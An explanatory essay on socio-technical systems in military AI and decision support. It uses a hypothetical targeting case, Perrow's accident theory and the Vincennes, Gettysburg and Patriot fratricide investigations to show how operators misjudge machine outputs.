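# Socio-technical systems in military AI: what operators can know about the tools they use

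## What a socio-technical system is and what an operator can know

A socio-technical system consists of people, technology, tasks and organisation that together produce a result none of them produces alone. Armed forces use AI inside such systems. Some of it guides weapons, but much of it is decision-support software, which gathers information, sorts it or makes recommendations for the human who decides. The operator is the person who uses the output to act or advise, such as an analyst or the commander who approves a strike.

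In a hypothetical case, a red box appears on an analyst's screen around a truck in a walled courtyard. The words "rocket launcher" and the number 0.91 appear beside the box. The analyst has ninety seconds to pass the recommendation to a commander or drop it.

Several parts of the system lie behind that box. A drone's camera took the picture at a slant and through haze. A radio link compressed the image and delivered it forty seconds late. An image-recognition model, trained mostly on images of launchers in open desert, matched the shape and produced the score. A database listed the courtyard as part of an army depot, but a clerk last checked that entry four years ago. The display shows the score to two decimal places but doesn't show how old the image or the database entry is. A written procedure requires every score above 0.85 to go to the analyst and sets the ninety-second limit. The analyst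 is ten hours into a shift and has seen the tool be right all week. If the truck turns out to carry irrigation pipe, the mistake could have entered at any of these points, and most of them would look the same to the analyst.

### From the coal face to the targeting cell

The concept comes from British coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner who had become a fellow there, published a study of how mechanisation had affected miners. *Sociotechnical Systems*, a guide to the study by the podcast Talking About Organizations, summarises the change. Under the old "hand-got" method, a small team worked a short stretch of coal and did every task itself. The mechanised "longwall" method opened a much longer face. Managers spread the men along it and divided the work among three shifts, so no team or individual saw the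 whole job. The new method was more efficient in theory, but morale fell and the men quarrelled, blamed one another and resisted. Managers could no longer observe the whole operation either, and added layers of supervision.

In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that Bamforth returned from his old colliery with news of the Haighmoor seam, where miners had adapted the practices of hand-mining teams to a higher level of mechanisation. Groups there swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high. Engineers at the time designed whatever organisation the technology seemed to require, but Trist and Bamforth came to think that results depended on the fit between people and equipment, and that one should look for the best match instead of perfecting either alone.

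The Tavistock researchers tested this claim. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and similar haulage. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with a single task and its own pay. On the other, 41 men had formed one team, shared one pay note and rotated among the tasks. On the divided face, the cutters were paid by the yard and did not much mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers were paid by the ton and set roof supports with little thought for the men who had to move the conveyor next. Extra work that one group made for another took up a quarter of all the time at that face, while such work took up less than one per cent on the shared face. Absence was 20.0 per cent on the divided face and 8.2 per cent on the shared face. The divided face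 produced 67 per cent of its estimated potential and the shared face 95 per cent.

Some of the output gap came from poorer haulage on the divided face. The comparison also covered only two faces, and the men on one of them had chosen their own arrangement, so it cannot establish a general law. Still, nobody could have predicted the difference by inspecting the cutting machines. Each group did tolerably well by its own measure, and the losses appeared in another group's shift.

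Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2008), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, carried the idea into military command and control. Mitt Regan, a professor of jurisprudence at Georgetown University, applied it to military AI in the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025). Regan's complaint is that diplomats have concentrated on weapons that identify and strike targets without human intervention, while the more common use of AI is decision support, with a human making the final choice. Keeping a human there does not remove the risk. Whether a recommendation deserves belief still depends on which features the developers used to define a target, what confidence score counts as enough, how far today's conditions differ from the training data, and whether the operator can notice when they differ too much. (A difference between the data a model was trained or tested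 on and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift.)

Regan adds that the system keeps changing after delivery. Conditions become less like the training data, and operators informally begin to use a tool for jobs its makers never intended. Risks build up that neither "human error" nor "technical malfunction" fully describes, as in the USS *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Regan argues for examining these factors but does not measure how much any of them matters.

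### How parts that work can fail together

Three terms help to analyse such an arrangement. A dependency is something outside the tool that its output relies on, such as a database, a sensor or a network link. MetaConstellation, a platform from the American software company Palantir, has many. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes it as merging data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. A ship's crew can therefore distort the platform's output by transmitting a false identity, without tampering with Palantir's software.

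A circumstance is a condition of use that changes performance, such as weather, time pressure or an enemy's behaviour. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) gives an example from the Second World War, when Japanese operators reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway. Reusing codewords can lead to defeat in battle if an enemy collects and compares the messages, but it does little harm if nobody is listening.

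An interaction is an effect that arises when parts of the system act on one another and that testing each part alone would not show. Müller and colleagues describe a recent case in which senior US officials discussed an impending operation in Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal. An automatic contact suggestion had earlier stored a wrong number on one official's phone, nothing on the phone checked whose number it was, and a journalist ended up in the group. The encryption worked throughout, and the same contact error would have been only a nuisance if the phone had been used for ordinary social plans.

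Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed a theory of when socio-technical systems become dangerous. His *Accidents, Normal* describes systems with "interactive complexity", in which failures can combine in ways that designers, procedures and training did not anticipate. Feedback loops, shared connections and indirect information make this more likely. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a short explanation from the US government's health-care research agency, adds that no single operator in such a system can immediately foresee the consequences of a given action. A tightly coupled process allows little delay, follows a fixed sequence and has little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow argues that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that no single part explains.

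His founding case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which over half the reactor core melted. Four things failed, three of which had failed before and one of which was a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of these failures, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct and misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, until someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what was happening.

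The same kind of failure could happen in the courtyard case. The analyst sees that the model's label matches a database entry and takes the match as confirmation. But if the developers used that same database to label their training pictures, counting long trucks inside depots as launchers, the two pieces of evidence share an origin and their agreement is much weaker confirmation than it seems. The model would still pass its test, because the test pictures carry the same labels. The ninety-second limit makes the system tightly coupled, because it leaves the analyst no time to ask where either piece of evidence came from.

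People chose that limit and could choose another. Perrow notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. He is less optimistic about command, because fast, fixed processes call for central decisions, while unexpected interactions call for decisions by the people close enough to notice them, and an organisation has trouble doing both. Supporters of a rival theory, high reliability theory, have more confidence in training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level. Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces and found high reliability theory the weaker one, though Perrow has a stake in that result because the other theory is his own.

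### Three things an operator might know

Understanding a tool can mean knowing how it works inside, how often it is right in given conditions, or whether it is working properly now. "Does the analyst understand the tool?" is a poor question because it does not distinguish between these three kinds of knowledge.

The engineer who built the courtyard model can describe its structure, its training pictures and its threshold, but cannot work out from these its error rate in a hazy village at dusk. Models of this kind learn from examples, and even their developers have to test them and count the errors to find out how well they perform. Even a complete description of the model would not show that last night's database update failed.

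To know how often the tool is right, an operator needs a count of its past results but doesn't need to understand how it works. That count applies only to conditions like those in which it was made. Suppose a model detects 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless vehicles, which is its false alarm rate. Near a front line, 100 of every 1,000 vehicles might be launchers. The model then flags 90 launchers and 18 harmless vehicles, so 83 per cent of its red boxes are right. In a district where only 10 of every 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the same model flags 9 launchers and about 20 harmless vehicles. Fewer than a third of its boxes are now right, although the operator's screen has not changed. The 0.91 beside the box is the model's own score, and only a count in similar conditions can show whether boxes with that score hold launchers 91 times in 100.

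Whether the tool is working properly now depends on the lens, the link, the date of the database and the version of the software. A status light covers only part of this, because it turns green when the program is running, even if the data is stale. An operator who knows that the tool is working properly still doesn't know how well it performs. In the quiet district, for example, the model is working properly and most of its boxes are wrong.

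Regan argues in the Lieber Institute article that a software engineer, a commander deciding whether to deploy a tool and an operator at the front need different explanations of it. If that is right, many calls for "explainable" AI are too general. Knowing which pixels most affected the score may help the engineer a great deal, but the analyst with ninety seconds would probably find the date of the database entry more useful.

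### Who holds which piece

One person seldom has all these kinds of knowledge. Müller and colleagues divide the people around a military AI system into developers who create it, users who work with its output, and integrators who fit it into an organisation's existing equipment, data and procedures. A few people belong to more than one group. Developers often have little experience of military activity and users often have little technical training, while integrators have to understand both the military activity and the technology.

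In the courtyard example, roughly speaking, the developers know how the model works and how it scored on their own test pictures. The integrator knows which database feeds the display and how often anyone refreshes it. The analyst knows that it is harvest time and the roads are full of long trucks. Any of them might have doubted the red box if they had known what the others knew.

Müller and colleagues also explain why such knowledge may not be passed on. Integrators usually have less power than the senior people they serve, and may keep quiet about problems. A powerful user can overrule them or, if they are outside consultants, dismiss them. Users may also ask for less than they need. When the US military tried out a planning tool in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter their statements and avoided the richer method the tool offered. A display designer who gives users only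 what they ask for may well leave out the date of the database entry. Because good integration is invisible, people can also fail to learn from its absence. They overlook the connection between design and use and blame "design faults" or "user error", as *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), an earlier draft of the article, notes.

The evidence for this argument is limited. Müller and colleagues write about decisions to go to war, and they reason from concepts and historical episodes. They did not observe integrators at work in a targeting cell. Judgements in targeting are easier to check, because someone can, at least in principle, find out what was on the truck, whereas nobody can learn what would have happened had a war not begun. Whether anyone does check, and whether the answer reaches the analyst, again depends on how the work is organised.

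### Relying on a tool too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence counts against it. Wood and colleagues list it among the common objections to AI decision support, and experimenters have measured it. The term applies only when the analyst has that other evidence. An analyst who can see pipe ends sticking out of the truck but approves the strike because of the 0.91 is showing automation bias. If the picture is too poor to show the pipes and the display hides the age of the database entry, approving the strike is a mistake with a different cause, and training in critical thinking will not prevent it from happening again.

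The goal is calibrated trust, which means that an operator relies on a tool according to how reliable it is in the case at hand. Knowing its average accuracy is not enough for this. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time by day and 50% of the time at night, and is used equally in both. An operator who knows only the overall figure of 70% will trust it too little by day and too much at night. To do better, the operator needs separate figures for day and night, and some sign of whether the tool is working properly now. Knowing how the model works internally can help when no such figures exist (an engineer might guess that a model trained on desert pictures will struggle in a town), but it is a poor substitute for them.

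### Is everything a system?

A sceptic may object that "socio-technical" adds nothing, because everything is a system and every failure has many causes. The objection is partly right, because people can misuse "system" in the way Wood and colleagues argue they misuse "AI", a word now so broad that criticism of one military tool gets pinned on others that do not share its faults. Walker, Stanton and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical theory and NEC system design*, insisted that "sociotechnical" was more than a buzzword and supported this by naming design principles, such as responsible autonomy for working groups.

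Trist used the term "socio-technical" only for organisations whose output depends directly on their material means. Perrow regarded most accidents as preventable component failures, and he refused to count the *Challenger* space shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the *Exxon Valdez* as system accidents because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. A failure caused by an outdated target database that nobody bothered to correct might belong in the same group, and calling it a system failure could let the people responsible escape blame. Regan replies to such worries that several people can be accountable at several points, which is fair, provided that someone then names them.

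The concept is useful only if it makes predictions that could turn out false. It predicts that a tool's performance will change by more than its test scores suggest when the crew, the data or the pace of work changes. It also predicts that some failures will occur even though every part has passed its test, and that repairing one part alone will sometimes not improve the result. The coal-face comparison supports the first prediction, for mining. If test scores forecast results in the field regardless of who used a tool and how fast they had to work, a buyer could rely on the specification alone.

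Case studies of disasters cannot settle this alone. Perrow points out that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame A and B, without looking at the places that had both and no accident. A case can still show where a wrong output came from and who was in a position to catch it. Five questions draw that out, here with the answers for the courtyard:

1. **What did the operator see?** A box, a label, a score and the word "depot", none of them with a date.
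2. **What did the output depend on?** The camera, the link, the training pictures and the database, the last two perhaps not independent of each other.
3. **What had changed since the tool was tested or its data gathered?** The terrain, the share of harmless trucks on the road and possibly the use of the courtyard.
4. **What could the operator have checked in the time available?** In ninety seconds, the picture itself and perhaps one phone call.
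5. **Who else knew?** The clerk knew the age of the entry, and the developers knew that they had trained the model mostly on desert pictures. Neither was on the other end of that phone.

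## Two mistaken shootdowns by Aegis warships, 1988 and 2024

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024 another American cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both ships used the Aegis combat system. Investigators reconstructed both events in enough detail to answer most of the five questions at the end of the courtyard example.

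### What Aegis does and what its crew sees

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. When the radar detects an aircraft, the computer opens a track, which is a numbered record of the aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude that the computer keeps up to date. Ships exchange tracks by radio data link. The crew monitors the tracks from the combat information center, a room full of consoles.

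The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes the displays in front of the *Vincennes*'s captain and senior officers. Four large screens showed a flat map. Each track appeared as a symbol with a line for its course and speed, and an operator could attach a short label such as "F-14". The large screens could not show current altitude, so someone had to select the track and find its altitude among about ten items on a small console panel.

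Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queries an aircraft by radio, and a valid coded reply is a sign that the aircraft is friendly. Replies come in several modes. In 1988, both airliners and military aircraft used Mode III, while only military aircraft used Mode II. Only Mode IV, which was encrypted, gave firm proof that an aircraft was friendly. A reply in Mode II or III is a number set by the aircraft's crew, so it can suggest the aircraft's identity but not prove it.

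In both shootdowns, Aegis applied rules that people had written, and no machine learning was involved. One rule aboard the *Vincennes* labelled an unknown aircraft "assumed enemy" if it flew at 1,150 to 2,200 knots within certain limits of range and height. Flight 655 flew at less than 400 knots, so the rule did not apply, and people decided that it was a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in endorsing the report that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to distinguish types of aircraft.

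The cases are still relevant to AI because the officers faced the same problem as the analyst in the courtyard example. They had a label on a screen and a few minutes to act, and they could not see where the label came from. A learned model would add one more source of error. Aegis also recorded its computer's data second by second, so we can compare what the crew believed with that record.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

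Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late, while the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. Bandar Abbas was both a civilian and a military airfield, and Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there the week before. Intelligence reports had warned Captain Will Rogers to expect trouble around the 4 July holiday. Times below are Greenwich time, and distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

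| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft over the runway, 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Began a track and checked the airline schedule |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III reply only | An operator announced a Mode II reply and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching; another suggested an airliner |
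| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers held fire, though he had permission to engage at this range |
| 06:53:31 | 11,400 feet | Soon afterwards, an operator began reporting a descent |
| 06:54:05 | Just above 12,370 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the aircraft |

The F-14 label came from an IFF reply credited to the wrong aircraft. The operator responsible for identification used a separate IFF indicator, which received replies from one area at a time. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the reception area had to be moved by hand and stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The weather that morning let radio signals travel along the sea surface well beyond their usual range. A military aircraft on the ground probably replied with Mode II code 1100,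 which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The main Aegis computer, which ties every IFF reply to a track, recorded no Mode II reply for Flight 655, only Mode III code 6760, which the control tower had assigned.

The operator announced his reading over an internal voice circuit, and a colleague put "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen. Anyone who then looked at the screen saw the label but not the evidence for it, a momentary reply on one indicator.

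Other checks also failed for ordinary reasons. According to Cox (2018), *The Fog of War*, a history from the Navy's history office, a sailor missed the flight in the published schedule, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. The crew broadcast repeated warnings, but addressed them to an "unidentified" aircraft on a given course and speed, so a pilot might not have known they were meant for him. The ship's only radio for civilian frequencies was tuned to the distress channel, and retuning it could take an hour, so the crew could not quickly ask air traffic control about the flight. Flight 655 did not reply, and the crew took its silence as a sign of hostility.

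### Climbing or descending

The altitude reports are the hardest thing to explain. The airliner climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it. The tactical information coordinator was an enlisted operator whose job included passing on altitude readings, and his own panel showed a steady climb. Yet in the last half minute before the decision to fire, he repeatedly reported that the airliner was descending, and by the end he was shouting.

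However, the panel showed the climb only as a changing altitude, with no rate of climb and no word such as "ascending". The system recorded the aircraft at 11,400 feet at 06:53:31 and at 12,370 feet at 06:54:00, a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. To work this out, an operator had to select the track, remember its altitude, keep the track selected or find it again half a minute later, and subtract. A single reading was equally consistent with a climbing airliner and a diving fighter. Officers who watched only the large screens could not see the altitude.

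Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, and the figures lend this some support. The aircraft was at roughly 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles from the ship, so the two numbers were nearly the same just as the reports of a descent began. The range then fell to 11, 10 and 9 miles while the altitude kept rising. Anyone who mistook the range for altitude in thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, gave when he summarised the coordinator's reports. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but the tape shows it at 12,950 feet.

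Captain Rogers favoured a different explanation, based on track numbers. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate USS *Sides*, 18 miles away, had given the same aircraft the number 4131, and when the two ships' computers identified the duplicate, the *Vincennes*'s system adopted 4131. This freed 4474, and within minutes the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* sent it out as the number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. If someone on the *Vincennes* then asked about 4474, they would have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. Cox states as fact that Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots.

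For *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway compared the tapes with the witnesses' memories, interviewed Rogers and agreed with him. The speeds are the best evidence for this account. Flight 655 never went much above 385 knots, but the ship's report after the event put it at 445, a figure that misreading a range cannot produce. When an operator on the *Vincennes* called up track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, the aircraft with that track number was flying at 448 knots.

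Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had carried the same track number at the same time, but the theory requires only that one aircraft had the number after another. The theory has other problems, though. Track 4474 disappeared from the system about 40 seconds after the operator called it up, probably before the coordinator began reporting a descent. The coordinator also remembered noticing the change of number while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles out. Aegis kept no recoverable record of what Rogers and his closest advisers selected on their own displays, so nobody can check which number they asked about. Cox lists the Fogarty report among his sources, so his account is not independent evidence. The reused number may well explain the wrong speed, but confusion between range and altitude seems a better explanation for the reported descent.

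### Stress, design and the captain's decision

Fogarty himself put more weight on the crew's mental state. A psychiatrist and a physiologist advised him that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. On this account, once the coordinator was sure that he was watching an F-14, he unconsciously distorted later readings to fit that belief, an effect that the report calls "scenario fulfillment". After a leak, Time summed up the public version of this finding in the title *blaming men not machines*.

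Conditions on the ship were certainly stressful enough to rattle the crew. One of its two guns had jammed, and to aim the other, the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment flew off the desks. Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the boats. But nobody measured stress at the time. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed and inferred it from discrepancies between the tapes and the testimony, and a confusing display or a reused track number would produce the same discrepancies.

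Crist thought that the way Rogers had organised the room also deprived the ship of a second opinion. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and given him the radio link to the task force, leaving the usual air-defence post to an officer who had not finished qualifying for it. The officer beside Rogers had an altitude panel directly in front of him but did not look at it. He testified that he trusted the men who were reporting and had no reason to doubt them. Three others in the room also believed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had reached this view independently, because they all shared the same voice circuits.

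The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked, and without the F-14 label it would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile". Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone, and that altitude was among the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile. Crowe's argument is hard to reconcile with Rogers's decision to hold fire when the aircraft passed the 20-mile point, where he had permission to shoot. If he was waiting for a reason not to shoot, a clear report that the aircraft was ascending could have given him one.

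Commander David Carlson, captain of the *Sides*, tracked the same aircraft from an older, simpler ship. He saw it climb and detected no fighter radar, and the aircraft did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. According to Cox, Carlson concluded that it was an airliner but kept his view to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better equipment, had better information.

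Four years later, Dotterway judged stress less important than the official diagnosis had. The thesis identified the main cause as a lack of negative feedback, meaning that nothing in the arrangement countered a wrong belief once it had formed. Although the 1988 report found that Aegis "functioned as designed", its recommendations make much of the same case and propose changes to the design. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF listening area follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also proposed displaying "ascending" or "descending" and separating the vital data from the rest. Stress matters too, but it does most harm where a task depends on memory and subtraction, and a designer can remove those steps.

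### The Red Sea, December 2024

By the second case, crews had a much stronger test for friendly aircraft in Mode 5, a newer, encrypted form of IFF. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the naval blog Station HYPO, explains that the *Gettysburg*'s missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before any launch and will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. The safeguard works only if the answer gets through, because the challenge can't distinguish a friendly jet whose answer is lost from an enemy missile, which sends none.

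Suppose that ten friendly jets and two enemy missiles are in the air. If the IFF works perfectly, the only tracks without a reply are the two missiles. If it loses half the friendly replies, seven tracks have no reply, and five of them are friendly jets. The screen still labels each of these tracks "unknown". An operator who doesn't know that the equipment is losing replies will interpret the label as if the IFF were still working properly.

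The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. Marine Corps Times and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote it at length. The *Gettysburg* was the air-defence commander for the strike group around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. It had joined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December 2024 and had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. Its crew took no part in planning the air strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen that the carrier launched on the evening of 21 December, and the air wing's plan for defending the group did not reach every unit.

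The Houthis struck back earlier than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship missiles. Commanders switched some of the returning strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain enough that he called his superiors. Later, as the jets came back to land, people on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft were already aboard the carrier. Two jets still in the air were tagged "unknown". At about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time (early on 22 December in the Red Sea), the *Gettysburg* fired a missile at each, having mistaken the first for a Houthi cruise missile. The first jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them, ejected moments before it hit and were rescued. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

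Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The strike group's battle watch captain, who could have ordered the ship to cease fire, gave no such order for almost five minutes.

### Who knew what was broken

Several pieces of equipment were working badly that night, and different people knew about different ones.

The IFF had been failing on and off throughout the cruise. Crew members described old IFF data staying on the screen, Mode 5 replies not appearing, and the system failing to match replies with tracks from the cooperative engagement network, through which ships pool their radar data. Many watchstanders had seen these faults, but the watch on duty when the ship fired did not know that the IFF was out, and reports of the failures had not gone properly up the chain of command. Nobody on the ship could have known how far the problem reached. A Navy officer told reporters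 that the fault in how IFF worked with the other systems turned out to affect ships across the fleet.

Link 16, the data link that friendly aircraft and ships use to share their positions, had also been getting worse for weeks. On the night of the shootdown, it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the IFF were working. For the IFF, at least, this was not clearly automation bias, because the watch's colleagues had the evidence against the display and the watch did not.

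The cruiser had also reduced its own radar coverage until shortly before the launches so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar. All of these faults would have been harmless if the cruiser's crew had known that the jets were on their way to land on the *Truman*. The carrier's crew was expecting them, but the cruiser's crew believed that they had already landed.

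### What the Navy blamed

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the summary issued with the investigation, lists three causes: too little integrated training between the cruiser and the strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. It does not list equipment as a cause. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), officials repeatedly called all four mishaps of the deployment preventable.

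The evidence supports those three causes, but it does not justify leaving out the equipment failures. Seven days together in 45 is very little, and one member of the strike group's staff complained that they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. A crew that had practised more with the carrier might have asked whether every jet had really landed. But training would not have repaired the IFF. The Navy acted accordingly, spending more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis after the incident, alongside 15 training initiatives. The investigation itself listed the condition of the IFF, the cooperative network and Link 16 among the circumstances, but the summary does not mention that any of them had failed.

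Investigators held the captain responsible and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him, including faults he could have understood and worked around. He lost his command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the group.

Rogers was judged by an easier standard in 1988 and would probably have fared worse under the 2024 one. Fogarty found him prudent based on the information he had and used, although the correct information was on consoles a few feet away. Crist had ordered an administrative censure for one officer, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The standard affects learning as well as blame, because if a commander answers only for the information that reached him, investigators have less reason to ask why other information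 didn't.

### The two cases side by side

| Question | *Vincennes*, 1988 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operator see? | A flat map with the label "F-14"; altitude on a separate panel, with no rate of climb | Tracks tagged "unknown", on displays that could hold old IFF data |
| What did the output depend on? | The radar, the IFF listening area, shared track numbers and colleagues' spoken reports | Mode 5 replies, Link 16, pooled radar data and word from the carrier about its jets |
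| What had changed since testing? | A system meant mainly for the open ocean was working under busy airline routes, with a crew new to combat | IFF and Link 16 had degraded, and commanders had given the jets new tasks that night |
| What could they have checked in time? | The altitude, twice, on a panel within reach | Whether the carrier still had jets in the air |
| Who else knew? | The captain of the *Sides*, and an officer on the *Vincennes* who suggested an airliner | The carrier's crew, and other watchstanders who had seen the IFF fail |

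More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf in 1988. In the month before Flight 655 was shot down, US ships there challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. A crew whose experience came from such encounters would expect the next aircraft they challenged to be military. The task force first sent its ships airline schedules on 28 June, five days before the shootdown.

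Thirty-six years of new equipment changed the kind of mistake, but crews still needed a way to catch it. The computer on the *Vincennes* had the correct altitude and IFF code, and a better screen could have gotten them to the captain. On the *Gettysburg*, the IFF reply that would have blocked the missile apparently never registered, so rearranging the tracks on the screen could not have recovered it. That crew needed information about the IFF equipment itself. For instance, a display could compare the number of friendly aircraft answering with the number the carrier has in the air. A sudden gap would point to a fault before anyone had to judge a track.

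Mode 5 would not have helped Flight 655 either. Only friendly military aircraft can reply to it, so the crew of a modern cruiser still has to identify an airliner by its height, route and Mode III code.

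## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

The crew of the *Vincennes* classified an airliner as a fighter themselves, but in a Patriot battery, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, a computer classifies targets and, in one mode, also launches the missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar.

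### How a battery detects, classifies and fires

A typical battery has a radar, an engagement control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. The radar tracks objects in the air, and software compares each object's flight path and other features, including any identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, with stored criteria. Two operators in the control station see the result as a symbol for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other category.

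Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the Patriot system will not fire in semi-automatic mode unless an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If the crew hesitates or fails to notice something, the system will therefore hold fire in semi-automatic mode but launch in automatic mode. An operator can still abort the missile in flight in either mode.

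John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were unlikely to be in the way. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode.

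That changed after upgrades allowed Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to control each step. Crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the apparent success made the Army confident. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a congressional report that put the figure below 9 per cent.

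### Three incidents in eleven days

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March GMT, the date most reports use), the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men on board.

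The British summary describes a crew that chose to launch and does not mention the battery's mode, so it is weak evidence for the popular idea that the system fired by itself.

On 23 March, a Patriot crew mistook a friendly jet for an anti-radiation missile. The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to a friendly F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Americans had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

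Patriot missiles destroyed the F/A-18 near Karbala on 2 April as it flew back to its aircraft carrier. There are two accounts of why. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. A battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command post, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile too and concluded that it was the target. Each report made operators at the other sites more confident, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

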